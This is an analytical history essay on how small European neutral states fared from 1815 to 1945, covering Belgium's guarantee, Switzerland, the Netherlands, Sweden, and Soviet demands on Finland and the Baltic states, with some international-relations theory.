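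German troops also occupied Luxembourg on 2 August 1914, in breach of the 1867 treaty, but Grey treated that guarantee as collective and did nothing. The wording gave Britain an excuse for inaction, but Luxembourg also has no coast facing England, so comparing it with Belgium cannot show how much the wording alone mattered. The 1839 treaty was probably not enough to take Britain to war, and Britain might well have fought without it. The treaty probably helped Britain enter the war faster and more united, by giving reluctant ministers and a reluctant public a shared cause in a week when a divided government might have waited.

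### What the guarantee was worth

As protection from invasion the guarantee failed completely, and the Belgians paid heavily for it. De Schaepdrijver gives these figures:

- German troops killed about 5,500 civilians between August and October 1914, nearly 850 of them around Liège in four days.
- Almost 1.5 million people fled the country, out of 7.6 million, and some 600,000 stayed abroad until the armistice.
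- About 26,000 Belgian soldiers died in the war, half of them in its first three months.
- Germany imposed a war tax of 40 million francs a month, twenty times the country's pre-war tax revenue, and later raised it to 60 million.

The killings mostly followed setbacks for the German army, whose soldiers imagined civilian snipers everywhere. Belgium imported most of its grain, and only a large relief operation, organised by a Belgian committee and the American businessman Herbert Hoover, prevented famine. From October 1916 the occupiers deported workers for forced labour, and in 1917 they began stripping factories and shipping the machinery to Germany.

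The guarantee was more useful for restoring Belgium's independence than for protecting it. The Entente, the alliance of Britain, France and Russia, made the full restoration of Belgium a condition of any negotiations. In 1916 these three guarantors promised not to make peace until Belgium regained its independence and received a large indemnity. Belgium's treatment also influenced public opinion considerably in Britain and the United States. None of this would have helped if Germany had won. By 1915 many German leaders intended to keep Belgium under their control, despite the chancellor's promises.

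Letting the Germans through might have spared many lives. Luxembourg, which could only protest, suffered a milder occupation and also recovered its independence in 1918. But it did so because Germany lost, and an unopposed march through Belgium would have made a German victory more likely. Letting the Germans through would also have made Belgium a battlefield between two armies, with no claim on the sympathy of either. Refusal was defensible even if judged only by its effect on Belgian independence.

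### From alliance back to independence

After the First World War, Belgium wanted to end its compulsory neutrality. In 1920 it signed a military agreement with France that let the two general staffs plan together against a German attack. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium. Belgium ended the French agreement in March 1936, and on 7 March German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, in breach of Locarno. France and Britain did not respond with force.

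That weakened the case for relying on them, but much of the pressure for a new policy came from inside Belgium. Many Flemings, the country's Dutch speakers, saw the French agreement as another form of French-speaking dominance, and its secret terms made them more suspicious. Socialists also disliked it. In the election of May 1936, the far-right Rexists and the Flemish nationalists won 37 seats between them. The government wanted to lengthen military service but could not get the votes while opponents could say that Belgian conscripts would be serving French interests. France had also made a pact with the Soviet Union, which Belgians could see drawing them into a war over eastern Europe.

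In October 1936, King Leopold III told the cabinet that Belgium's new policy would be to stay out of its neighbours' quarrels and arm itself well enough to deter any of them from crossing its territory. He argued that even a defensive alliance would be inadequate, because an ally, however quick, would arrive after the invader's first blow, which might be crushing. Parliament approved longer military service that December.

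The government called this "independence", to distinguish it from the neutrality the powers had imposed in 1839, and Belgium was free to drop it at any time. In April 1937 Britain and France released Belgium from its Locarno obligations but kept their own promise to defend it. In October Germany declared that it would respect Belgian territory unless Belgium joined in military action against it. Belgium now had assurances from all three of its strong neighbours without having to ally with any of them, but it had less say in how Britain and France would defend it.

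### The captured plans and the eighteen days

When war came in September 1939, Belgium declared itself neutral and mobilised, eventually calling up more than 600,000 men. France and Britain expected Germany to attack through Belgium again and planned to move in to meet the attack. The Belgian government would not hold open staff talks or let Allied troops enter before an attack, since either might give Germany a pretext to invade. Some information passed through secret contacts, but the Allied armies could not fortify the line they meant to hold. When the French reached it in May 1940, they found the anti-tank obstacles incomplete and partly in the wrong place.

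On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft got lost and came down near Mechelen-aan-de-Maas, in eastern Belgium. A staff officer on board was carrying plans for an attack on the Low Countries and failed to burn them all. Belgium warned the Dutch and the Allies. The Allies moved troops up to the Belgian border and asked to enter, but the Belgian government refused. It was not sure the papers were genuine, and admitting the Allies would have ended Belgium's neutrality and perhaps brought on the invasion it hoped to avoid. Germany postponed the attack, partly because of the lost papers and partly because of bad weather. In February Hitler approved a different plan, with the main armoured thrust further south through the hilly, wooded Ardennes. Historians disagree about how much the loss of the papers contributed to the change.

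Germany invaded on 10 May 1940 without an ultimatum. About 80 German soldiers landed in gliders on top of Eben-Emael, the fortress guarding the crossings north of Liège, and its garrison surrendered the next day. While the best Allied armies advanced into Belgium as planned, German tanks came through the Ardennes, crossed the Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting those armies off. Leopold surrendered on 28 May. Unlike in the First World War, the Belgian army kept no part of the country. The occupation lasted until the autumn of 1944 in most places, and the occupiers deported about 25,000 Jews, of whom very few survived.

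### Whether an open alliance would have helped

If Belgium had kept its alliance after 1936, Allied troops could have prepared positions there and perhaps occupied them before the attack. This might have mattered most in the Ardennes, where Belgian light infantry had orders to block the roads and then withdraw northwards, while French cavalry was coming up from the south. The two forces had no common plan. At the village of Bodange, a single Belgian company held up part of a German armoured division for several hours. A joint defence of those roads could have delayed the Germans by days, giving the French at Sedan time they lacked.

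But alliances with France and Britain did not save Poland, which Germany conquered in about five weeks in 1939. The decisive breakthrough in 1940 came against French troops on French soil, and a treaty with Belgium could have done little to strengthen them. Moving more Allied divisions into northern Belgium sooner would have left more of them encircled. Belgium also probably could not have raised such a large army while keeping the French alliance, because the votes for the army depended on giving the alliance up.

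An open alliance would probably not have prevented the invasion, but it might have lengthened the campaign if the Belgian, French and British armies had spent years planning together and had taken the threat of an attack through the Ardennes seriously. By January 1940 it was too late for that, and letting the Allies in then would have changed little unless Germany had attacked at once under its old plan. Once France collapsed, neither alliance nor neutrality could have kept Belgium free. Belgium did not return to neutrality after the war, and it became a founding member of NATO in 1949.

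## Neutral states that escaped invasion, 1815 to 1945

In November 1815 the great powers signed a declaration in Paris that recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality and guaranteed its territory. No foreign army has invaded Switzerland since. The signatories included all five powers that later guaranteed Belgium, and the two guarantees had similar terms, so they cannot explain why Belgium was invaded and Switzerland was not.

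### Switzerland and the Alpine passes

France invaded Switzerland in 1798, French, Austrian and Russian troops fought there the next year, and an Austrian army crossed it on the way to France in December 1813. Whoever held the Alpine passes could move troops between Germany and Italy. France and Austria, which ruled much of northern Italy after 1815, each wanted to keep the other from using the passes, and Swiss neutrality closed them to both. The Swiss also wanted neutrality, and a diplomat from Geneva, Charles Pictet de Rochemont, drafted the declaration of Swiss neutrality.

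Switzerland's terrain also helped it avoid invasion. An army marching between Germany and Paris has easier routes than the Jura and the Alps, and in 1914 Germany went through Belgium.

The Swiss defended their neutrality with a militia. Men trained for a few months, kept their rifles at home and returned for refresher courses, so in September 1939 a country of about 4.2 million people could call up more than 400,000 soldiers within days. But the army had no operational plans, too little heavy artillery, and almost no tanks or military aircraft, according to *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), the report of the Independent Commission of Experts (the Bergier Commission), which the Swiss government appointed to investigate the country's wartime record. The Swiss and French armies also had a secret understanding to fight together if Germany attacked Switzerland.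 German troops captured papers about it in France in June 1940, but Hitler never used them as a pretext for war.

### Why Germany did not invade Switzerland

After France fell in June 1940, Germany, Italy and the territory they controlled almost completely surrounded Switzerland. Historians have credited Switzerland's survival to its army, to Germany's other priorities, and to its usefulness to the German war economy.

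The Swiss commander, General Henri Guisan, decided to withdraw most of the army into a fortified redoubt in the Alps. On 25 July he announced that the army would go on defending the country from there. This meant giving up most of the lowlands, where most Swiss lived. But the army could still hold or blow up the Gotthard and Simplon railway tunnels, so Germany could have lost the railways to Italy even if it had taken Zurich and Bern.

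The Swiss mined the tunnels only in the summer of 1942, and then only partly, but the Germans apparently believed from 1940 that they were mined. The rest of the defence was also weak in 1940, when it mattered most. According to the Independent Commission of Experts, the number of soldiers on duty fell from about 450,000 to 150,000 between July and October. A report in August found that 75 per cent of the troops no longer expected an order to fight if Germany attacked. In October, German planners assumed that Switzerland would surrender quickly, although they may have been wrong.

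The German army began planning an invasion of Switzerland soon after France surrendered in 1940 and revised its plans, later known as Operation Tannenbaum, into the autumn. Hitler never ordered the attack. Britain was still fighting, and from September he was turning his attention to the Soviet Union. The Swiss had little idea how much danger they were in. Their fear of invasion was high in May 1940 and March 1943, when the military threat was small, but low in the summer of 1940, when the Germans were drawing up their plans.

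Switzerland was also useful to Germany, as the commission's figures show:

- **Gold.** Almost four-fifths of the gold that Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, shipped abroad went through Switzerland.
- **Credit.** The Swiss government paid its exporters for goods that Germany and Italy had not yet paid for. These loans reached 1,121 million francs, and the commission considers them a breach of neutrality.
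- **Arms.** Swiss firms exported arms, ammunition and fuses worth 980 million francs between 1940 and 1944. Germany bought 606 million francs' worth and Britain 28 million, almost all of it in 1940.
- **Rail transit.** Coal shipments across Switzerland to Italy rose from 1.8 million tons in 1939 to 5.8 million in 1941, about half of Italy's coal imports.

In return, Germany supplied coal and raw materials and let some Swiss exports through its blockade to Britain and the United States. Switzerland needed this trade because it grew only about half its food when the war began and had almost no coal. The Allies also found Switzerland useful, and sold its central bank more than twice as much gold as the Axis powers did, partly to pay for services that helped their war effort.

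The tunnels are part of both the military and the economic explanation. Germany could use them as long as it left Switzerland alone, and would probably lose them if it attacked. This deterrent was still developing in the autumn of 1940, when the redoubt was mostly a plan and the largest loans and gold purchases were about a year away. But a trade agreement signed on 9 August had shown that Germany could gain a lot from a surrounded country without fighting. Hitler probably held back that year because he had more urgent campaigns and expected Switzerland to cooperate anyway. The tunnels and trade mattered more from 1941.

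None of this would have protected Switzerland for long if Germany had won the war. Most Swiss expected that Hitler would sooner or later make their country a vassal state or divide it up. According to the Independent Commission of Experts, nobody disputed that Switzerland escaped mainly through good luck and the Allies' fighting.

### Gold and refugees

Foreign suppliers no longer accepted German marks but accepted Swiss francs, so Germany sold gold for francs and used them to buy tungsten, manganese and oil from countries such as Portugal, Spain and Romania. Those countries' central banks could exchange the francs for gold in Switzerland. The Swiss National Bank bought gold worth 1,231 million francs from the Reichsbank, or about $280 million according to the news agency JTA. Swiss commercial banks bought another 101 million francs' worth.

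Much of this gold was stolen. The Independent Commission of Experts estimates that the Reichsbank held about 1,100 million francs' worth in September 1939, including the Austrian and Czech reserves it had taken over. The Reichsbank sold 1,600 to 1,700 million francs' worth to Switzerland. The Germans meanwhile seized 1,582 million francs' worth from the central banks of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Just under 120 kilograms of the gold sold to Switzerland came from valuables that the SS had taken from its victims, including dental gold.

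The Swiss National Bank's directors had seen signs of looting since 1940, and the Allies warned them in January 1943, but they kept buying gold from Germany until the last weeks of the war. Afterwards they said the purchases had helped to prevent a German attack. One letter supports them. In November 1940 the economist Per Jacobsson wrote that the Reichsbank's vice-president saw the convertible franc as a reason to leave Switzerland free. But the chairman of the Swiss bank did not mention this when he forwarded the letter to ministers, and the commission concludes that protection may have been an effect of the purchases but was not their main motive. Its critics Philippe Marguerat and Jean-Christian Lambelet argue that the bank was trying to keep prices stable. The commission replies that buying gold increases the money supply and so pushes prices up. In 1946 Switzerland paid the Allies 250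 million francs to settle their claims over the gold.

Switzerland gave refuge to about 60,000 civilians fleeing Nazi persecution, just under half of them Jewish. The commission estimates that it also turned back or deported more than 20,000 people. Wartime statistics list about 24,500 refusals, but some people tried to enter more than once. The Nazi hunter Serge Klarsfeld disputed the commission's findings and put the number of Jews refused at under 5,000, according to Swissinfo's *Probe lays bare Swiss wartime role*. His figure covers only Jews, while the commission's covers all refugees, but the two still conflict because the commission believes that a large proportion of those turned back before the spring of 1944 were Jewish.

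Fear of Germany explains little of Switzerland's policy of turning refugees away. Swiss officials themselves asked Germany in 1938 to mark the passports of its Jewish citizens. In August 1942, when they already knew about mass killings, they decided to refuse people fleeing "solely for reasons of race". The Independent Commission of Experts attributes the policy largely to older fears of foreigners and to anti-Semitism, and finds that food shortages did not determine it. Trade with Germany may have helped Switzerland survive, but turning refugees away probably did not make it safer.

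### The Netherlands, 1914 to 1918

The Netherlands had chosen to be neutral, and no great power guaranteed its neutrality. Unknown to the Dutch, Germany had dropped the Dutch route from its war plan because it hoped to gain more from a neutral neighbour than from the use of Dutch railways. The Dutch government ordered general mobilisation on 31 July 1914, a day before Germany did, and put 200,000 men in the field from a population of 6.5 million (Kruizinga, Moeyes and Klinkert, *The Netherlands*, 2014). If Germany attacked in force, the army planned to retreat behind flooded land around the main cities and try to hold out until help came.

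Trade caused the Netherlands more trouble than defence. Britain was blockading Germany and feared that German firms would import through Rotterdam. It wanted a promise that goods landed there would not go on to Germany. The Dutch government could not promise this without favouring one side and breaking a treaty on free navigation of the Rhine, so a group of businessmen founded a private company, the Netherlands Oversea Trust, which made the promise instead. From January 1915 importers brought in overseas goods through the company and signed contracts not to re-export them to Germany. Dutch farmers meanwhile sold large amounts of their own produce to Germany, until the government began dividing agricultural exports equally between Germany and Britain in 1916.

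In March 1916 Germany told the Dutch that the British were about to land in the coastal province of Zeeland. The report was false. The Dutch government had no evidence for it but cancelled all army leave, which made the army 10 per cent larger overnight. This showed Germany that the Dutch would guard their coast against Britain, which was what Germany most needed from them.

During the First World War, Dutch neutrality protected Germany's right flank in Belgium and kept British troops away from its supply lines. It also helped Britain by keeping the Dutch coast and ports from German control. Neither side wanted a longer front in wet, muddy country. Kruizinga and colleagues think these shared interests kept the Netherlands out of the war, and they are probably right, since Dutch commanders knew their army could not stop either side.

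The Netherlands stayed out of the First World War but still suffered economic losses and pressure from both sides. The number of ships entering Dutch ports fell from 16,996 in 1913 to 1,779 in 1918, and national output fell by about a fifth. In March 1918 the United States and Britain seized the Dutch merchant ships in their ports. Germany then demanded the right to send sand and gravel across the Dutch province of Limburg, and the Dutch agreed on condition that Germany did not use them for military purposes.

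### Sweden, 1939 to 1945

Germany needed Sweden's iron ore more than anything else from Scandinavia. Sweden sold Germany 8 to 10 million tons of it in most years between 1939 and 1943. Early in 1940 Britain and France asked to send troops through northern Norway and Sweden to help Finland against the Soviet Union, a route that would also have taken them to the ore mines. Sweden refused, partly because it expected Germany to respond by invading.

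Germany occupied Denmark and Norway in April 1940 and cut Sweden off from most Western trade. In July the Swedish government agreed to let German soldiers cross the country by rail on their way to and from leave. They made about two million journeys before Sweden ended the arrangement in August 1943. In June 1941 Sweden also let a fully armed division of about 15,000 men cross from Norway to Finland for the attack on the Soviet Union. Letting troops cross was a more serious breach of the Hague rules than anything Switzerland did on its railways. Switzerland never had to decide whether to let troops cross, because the German army used other routes.

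By leaving Sweden alone, Germany got Swedish ore without fighting for it, repairing sabotaged mines or garrisoning another country. Britain gained less from Swedish neutrality, but it bought ball bearings and gathered intelligence in Sweden, and the alternative was probably a German occupation. In October 1943 Sweden took in more than 7,000 Jews from Denmark, and it later trained Norwegian troops in exile. As Germany weakened, Sweden gave in to Allied pressure to reduce its exports to Germany, and it ended most of them by early 1945.

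### How many neutrals escaped

The table includes neutrals that failed, because leaving them out would make Swiss and Swedish neutrality look more effective than it was. It covers every sovereign state wholly or partly in Europe that had more than 100,000 people, was not a great power, and was not at war at the end of September 1939. These criteria exclude Italy and the Soviet Union as great powers, Slovakia because it had joined the attack on Poland, and microstates such as Liechtenstein. Only European territory counts, and each state appears under whatever first ended its neutrality.

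| What happened by 8 May 1945 | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed out of the war and escaped invasion | 5 | Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Escaped invasion but declared war on Germany in February 1945 | 1 | Turkey |
| Joined the war on Germany's side | 3 | Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania |
| Germany or Italy invaded | 7 | Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Yugoslavia |
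| The Soviet Union invaded or occupied | 4 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania |
| Britain occupied | 1 | Iceland |

Five of the 21 stayed out to the end, or six counting Turkey, which declared war too late to do any fighting. Location explains more of the difference than military strength does. Ireland stayed out with a tiny army, while Greece did not, though it was strong enough to drive back the Italian invasion. Ireland lay behind Britain, and Spain and Portugal lay behind the Pyrenees. Germany could get what it wanted from Sweden and Switzerland by trade, but it wanted Norway's coast for its navy and to protect its ore shipments.

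The two world wars also show that a neutral's own policy could guarantee little. Kruizinga lists six European states that were still neutral in November 1918: Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Germany invaded three of them in 1940, although they had followed much the same policy as before. In the Netherlands, Germany now wanted airfields and coast for its war against Britain, and it meant to keep the Allies away from the Ruhr, its industrial region.

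### What small states learned from the wars

After the Second World War, the Netherlands and Norway gave up neutrality and joined NATO, while Sweden and Switzerland stayed out. In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994), the political scientist Dan Reiter argues that their wartime experiences explain the difference. In his view, leaders draw simple lessons from very large events, mostly about which policies succeed and which fail. He therefore expects a neutral state that escaped invasion to choose neutrality again, and one that was invaded to look for allies. Likewise, he expects states to form alliances again if they worked and avoid them if they did not.

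In *Crucible of Beliefs* (1996), Reiter compared how well two learning hypotheses and *balance-of-threat theory* predicted the alliance choices of small powers in the twentieth century. The learning hypotheses hold that states draw on past experience, while balance-of-threat theory holds that they choose allies according to how threatening other states are. Reiter combined statistical analysis with case studies, and asked why Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined NATO when Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did not. He found that past experience predicted the choices far better than the level of threat did, but that only a state's own experience mattered, especially its experience in a world war.

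The six countries in that comparison fit the theory well, but others fit it badly. Portugal stayed neutral and escaped invasion, yet became a founding member of NATO in 1949. Turkey also avoided the fighting, but joined in 1952 after the Soviet Union demanded bases on the straits leading to the Black Sea. Belgium ended its alliance with France in 1936 even though it had no new war to learn from.

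Experience is also hard to separate from geography. Germany invaded Norway and the Low Countries because of their location, which had not changed when the Soviet Union became the main threat. A Norwegian minister who considered only geography might also have chosen NATO in 1949. If a statistical measure of threat misses this kind of exposure, it will understate how much threat mattered. Some governments also had little choice. Finland's, for example, could not have joined a Western alliance without risking a Soviet attack.

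Much of Reiter's finding still holds despite these objections, because a few exceptions do not disprove a tendency. The objections count more heavily against his stronger claim that leaders ignore the level of threat. Sweden had better reason than almost any other country to trust neutrality, but it joined NATO in 2024 because Russia had invaded Ukraine.

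## Finland and the Baltic states under Soviet demands, 1939 to 1940

Within three weeks in the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union made military demands on four neutral neighbours: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. The three Baltic governments let Soviet troops in, and the Soviet Union annexed their countries the next summer. Finland refused, lost a war and kept its independence. The four countries differed in much more than their answers, which weakens the common argument that their fates prove a small state should resist early.

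### The pact and the demands

On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression treaty with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe into spheres of interest. Finland, Estonia and Latvia fell to the Soviet side and Lithuania to the German side, until a second agreement on 28 September moved most of Lithuania to the Soviet side. The Baltic governments never saw the texts but soon guessed the outline. According to *The Molotov Ribbentrop Pact* (2025), Estonian officers had worked it out by 26 August. In September Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland. Germany was the only other great power that could easily send forces into the Baltic, and it had agreed not to interfere.

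The table sets out the terms the Baltic governments signed and the first written demands on Finland.

| | Estonia, 28 September | Latvia, 5 October | Lithuania, 10 October | Finland, 14 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bases | Two islands, the port of Paldiski, airfields | Ports of Liepāja and Ventspils, airfields | Inland garrisons and airfields | Port of Hanko, on a 30-year lease |
| Most Soviet troops allowed | 25,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
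| Land | None ceded | None ceded | Received Vilnius, taken from Poland | To cede 2,761 km² and receive 5,529 km² |
| Military alliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proposed, then dropped |
| Answer | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |

### Estonia's five days

Estonia's foreign minister, Karl Selter, went to Moscow on 24 September to sign a trade agreement. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded a military alliance and bases instead. He complained that a Polish submarine interned in Tallinn had escaped and now threatened Soviet shipping. The Estonian delegates' record, *Minutes of the Soviet-Estonian Negotiations for the Mutual Assistance Pact of 1939* (1968), records that Molotov advised Selter not to count on Britain or Germany and asked him not to make the Soviet Union use force. Selter replied that Estonian neutrality already served Soviet security by keeping the Baltic calm,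 but Molotov was not interested.

Selter came back on 27 September with authority to negotiate, and Molotov raised the demand. Molotov said an unknown submarine had sunk a Soviet steamer, so the Soviet Union now needed 35,000 soldiers around Estonia, who would also protect the country's internal order. The Estonians called this an occupation. Stalin joined the meeting, agreed to keep the troops inside the bases and cut their number to 25,000. The next day the Estonians also kept the main naval base out of their capital, though Soviet ships could use the capital's port for up to two years.

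These were real concessions on paper, but Stalin also remarked that once a country admits one foreign regiment, it no longer matters in principle whether more follow. Selter answered that the difference between one regiment and ten also mattered. The Estonians twice found the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, in the waiting room as they left the talks.

The Soviet-Estonian treaty stated that its enforcement must not impair Estonia's sovereignty, economic system or political structure. The 25,000 Soviet troops, who outnumbered Estonia's peacetime army of 22,500, could stay only while the European war lasted, under a confidential protocol printed with the *Pact of Mutual Assistance Between the U.S.S.R. and Estonia* (1968).

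President Konstantin Päts and his cabinet signed the pact because they believed the Soviet threat. Parming (1968) recounts in *Negotiating in the Kremlin* that they expected that war would annihilate the Estonian people and thought the nation's long-term chances were better under the pact. The delegates in Moscow reasoned the same way, writing that the future has nothing to offer a people already destroyed.

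### Finland's five weeks

The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland published the government's side of the talks in *The Development of Finnish–Soviet Relations During the Autumn of 1939* (1940). The introduction argues the Finnish case, but the book also prints the Soviet notes, so readers can follow how both positions changed.

When the Soviet invitation came on 5 October, Foreign Minister Eljas Erkko stayed at home and sent J. K. Paasikivi, a former prime minister with no power to make decisions. The Soviet minister in Helsinki complained that the Baltic states had behaved quite differently. Finland also called up its reserves that month, calling it refresher training, so its army was already in the field while its delegates negotiated. By contrast, Estonia's foreign minister, Karl Selter, had told Stalin that his country had not mobilised.

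Molotov first proposed an alliance like Estonia's, and dropped it when the Finns objected that it would end their neutrality. The written demands of 14 October concerned the defence of Leningrad, which lay 32 kilometres from the Finnish border:

- **Hanko.** Guns at this port west of Helsinki, together with guns at Paldiski across the water, could close the Gulf of Finland to enemy ships.
- **The Karelian Isthmus.** Finland was to move the border back from Leningrad as far as Koivisto on the coast, and both sides were to dismantle their fortifications.
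- **Islands.** Finland was to give up several islands in the Gulf, and part of a peninsula on the Arctic coast.

In return the Soviet Union offered twice as much land further north. The Finns replied that it had no comparable military or economic value.

The two sides came close to agreement on the islands. Finland offered most of them on 23 October and later added half of Suursaari, which it had at first wanted to leave out of the talks. On the Isthmus, it first offered one small salient and then a wider strip. It refused to go as far as Koivisto, which was close to both Viipuri, Finland's largest export port, and the western end of the main Finnish defensive line. It also refused to give up Hanko, because foreign troops there "could also be used for an attack upon Finland".

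Moscow then softened its terms. On 23 October it reduced the proposed garrison to 4,000 men, who would leave when the war between Germany and the Western powers ended. In early November it stopped asking for the demolition of the fortifications. It also suggested that Finland either sell Hanko, so that the base would no longer stand on Finnish soil, or hand over a few islands just east of the town.

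It is unclear how much Moscow had given up. On 6 November Erkko told the American minister in Helsinki that the Russians had dropped their demand for a mainland base and would be satisfied with islands, according to *The Minister in Finland (Schoenfeld) to the Secretary of State*. According to the Finnish government's book, Moscow never withdrew the demand for Hanko and offered the islands only as an alternative. Finland rejected the demands for both Hanko and the islands on 9 November.

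Erkko also passed on a private message from Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's closest associates, who advised Finland to grant the base and said that Germany could not help. Paasikivi and Marshal Gustaf Mannerheim, who would command the army, both favoured conceding more, but the cabinet did not, partly because it doubted that the Soviet Union would attack. The Finnish historian Kimmo Rentola tells Moore in *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola* (2023) that the Finns thought an attack in midwinter without an ultimatum was unlikely.

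The delegates left Moscow on 13 November. On 26 November Molotov accused Finland of killing four Soviet soldiers with artillery fire near the village of Mainila. Finnish border guards had seen the shells land and traced the shots to the Soviet side. Finland proposed a joint inquiry and then offered to pull its troops back from the border. The Soviet Union renounced its non-aggression treaty with Finland, which was due to run until 1945, and invaded on 30 November.

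### Why three governments signed and one refused

On paper, the three Baltic states together were stronger than Finland. ICDS's *The Loss of the Baltics’ Independence* (2018), an article from an Estonian defence institute, estimates that they could have mobilised about 570,000 men against Finland's 295,000. They had some 900 artillery pieces to Finland's 418, and more than 400 aircraft to its 114.

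The figure of 570,000 is closer to a count of men of military age than of soldiers. By one estimate, the three Baltic states had weapons for only 340,000 men. That is still more than Finland mobilised, but it assumes that the three armies would call up their men at the same time under a joint command, which did not exist. Estonia faced the first demand alone and could arm 104,000 men.

Terrain made the Finnish army more effective than its size suggests. Finland's border with the Soviet Union was about twice as long as that of the Baltic states, but forests and lakes confined an attacker to a few roads in the north and the narrow Karelian Isthmus in the south. Latvia's 296-kilometre border with the Soviet Union had no natural obstacles.

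Finland could also import weapons through Sweden and Norway. Germany sold arms to Sweden during the war, and Sweden passed its own arms on to Finland. By late September, German and Soviet forces stood on all the outer land borders of the Baltic states, and the two powers controlled the Baltic Sea. ICDS concludes that the Baltic states could have fought only a short war.

Better cooperation might have helped the Baltic states bargain with the Soviet Union. Estonia and Latvia had been military allies since 1923, and Lithuania joined them in a diplomatic pact in 1934, but the three never agreed on which country threatened them most. Lithuania's quarrels were with Poland and Germany. Latvia's generals worried most about Germany, while Estonia's leaders worried about the Soviet Union. In the autumn of 1939 each government negotiated alone. Estonia's treaty weakened Latvia's position, because Estonia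 had already agreed to host Soviet forces when Latvia negotiated a week later. Finland had no ally, since Sweden would not promise troops.

ICDS puts much of the blame on authoritarian rule, which began in Lithuania in 1926 and in Estonia and Latvia in 1934. All three governments told their people that the pacts were voluntary agreements between equals, and in June 1940 they still described the Red Army as a friend. Finland's cabinet consulted the party leaders in parliament before its reply of 31 October and found them unanimous.

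Authoritarian rule probably explains the silence about the Soviet demands better than it explains why the Baltic governments signed. A better-informed public might have demanded resistance, but it could not have opened a supply route. Czechoslovakia was a democracy, yet it gave up its border fortifications without a fight in 1938. Finland refused mainly because it thought it could survive a war, and because it had seen the three Baltic states sign before it had to decide.

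### How the bases became an occupation

The Baltic pacts lasted less than nine months. While Germany was defeating France, the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Lithuania on 14 June 1940 and to Latvia and Estonia on 16 June. Estonia had eight and a half hours to reply. The Soviet Union demanded that Estonia form a new government that would carry out the pact honestly, and that it give more Soviet troops free passage into the country's main centres. One stated purpose was to prevent "acts of provocation against the Soviet garrisons".

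The bases thus gave Moscow the pretext for its next demand and the means to enforce it. In September 1939 Estonia could at least have met an invader at the border. By June 1940 Soviet soldiers, ships and aircraft were already inside the country, and more troops were waiting outside. All three governments gave in. Elections in July offered voters a single list of candidates, the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, and Moscow annexed the countries in August. Soviet authorities deported Päts, who died in captivity in 1956.

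The commitment problem can also cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why this problem is severe when states bargain over territory. A fortress or harbour is part of what they are dividing, but it also affects who would win a war, so the state that gives it up enters the next negotiation weaker.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that full independence is worth 100 a year to a small state over ten years, or 1,000 in total, and that its neighbour gains as much as the state loses.

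1. If the small state fights now, it has a 40 per cent chance of keeping everything, and the war costs it 100. Fighting is worth 300 to it on average.
2. The neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of taking everything, and the war costs it 150. War is worth 450 to it.
3. A lasting half-and-half division would give each side 500, so both would prefer it to war.
4. But suppose the neighbour's half includes the small state's fortifications. After a year it can take the rest unopposed, and the small state ends up with only 50.

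The small state should then fight unless it thinks its neighbour is at least 56 per cent likely to keep its word, which is a lot of trust to place in a government that has just broken other treaties.

If the small state's chance of holding out is only 10 per cent, fighting is worth nothing, because the expected gain of 100 only covers the losses. Signing is worth 50 even if the small state is certain that its neighbour will cheat. The Estonian government thought it was in this position, while the Finnish government thought its chance of holding out was higher, so the two could choose differently even if they distrusted Stalin equally.

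Fearon adds that if the two sides can transfer land in small enough pieces, each transfer barely changes the military odds, and they can keep adjusting the bargain peacefully. Such a war becomes likely only when the smallest workable concession shifts the odds sharply. Powell (2006) argues that much the same mechanism operates when a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger.

Fearon uses the Winter War as an example of his theory. He writes that Finland refused to cede some tiny islands because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. But Finnish documents show that Finland had offered most of those islands. It refused the base at Hanko and the border at Koivisto, which would have weakened its defences far more. These facts fit Fearon's theory better than his own account does, because Finland was willing to make small concessions but not large ones.

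Parming thinks the Soviet Union planned the annexation from the start and used the pacts as a first step. The order of events fits that view, but it would be much the same if Stalin had decided on annexation only when France collapsed. The commitment problem exists in either case, because even a government that meant to keep its promise in October could find it easy to break by June.

### The Winter War

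The Soviet Union invaded Finland expecting a quick victory. At Terijoki, just across the border, it set up a "Democratic Republic of Finland" under Otto Kuusinen, a Finnish communist who lived in Moscow. It signed an alliance with this government on 2 December, then told the League of Nations that it was not at war with Finland. The League expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December. Few Finns supported Kuusinen, partly because Stalin's police had killed or imprisoned most of the Finnish communists who had fled to the Soviet Union.

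Finnish troops stopped the main offensive on the Karelian Isthmus in December, and in the northern forests they cut Soviet columns into pieces on narrow roads. In February the Red Army attacked the Isthmus again with far more artillery and broke through. Finland signed a peace treaty on 12 March 1940, after 105 days of war.

About 25,000 Finns died. More than 120,000 Soviet soldiers died, according to History Today's *‘How Finland Survived Stalin’ by Kimmo Rentola review*. Finland lost about 35,000 square kilometres, nearly thirteen times what Moscow had asked for in October, without receiving any land in return. It gave up the whole Isthmus, including Viipuri, and leased Hanko after all. More than 400,000 people left the ceded areas and had to resettle elsewhere in Finland. Paasikivi reminded Molotov at the peace talks that Stalin had been content with far less before the war, but this changed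 nothing, as Lähteenmäki (2014) recounts in *Bad blood and humiliation*.

Kuusinen's puppet government poses a problem for Fearon's account. If Stalin wanted to control all of Finland from the beginning, the two sides could not have reached a settlement. The Soviet concessions of October and November suggest that he would have accepted a limited deal at that point, while the puppet government suggests that he wanted the whole country once he chose war. Both can be true if Stalin's aims grew with his opportunities, which is what the Finnish government feared.

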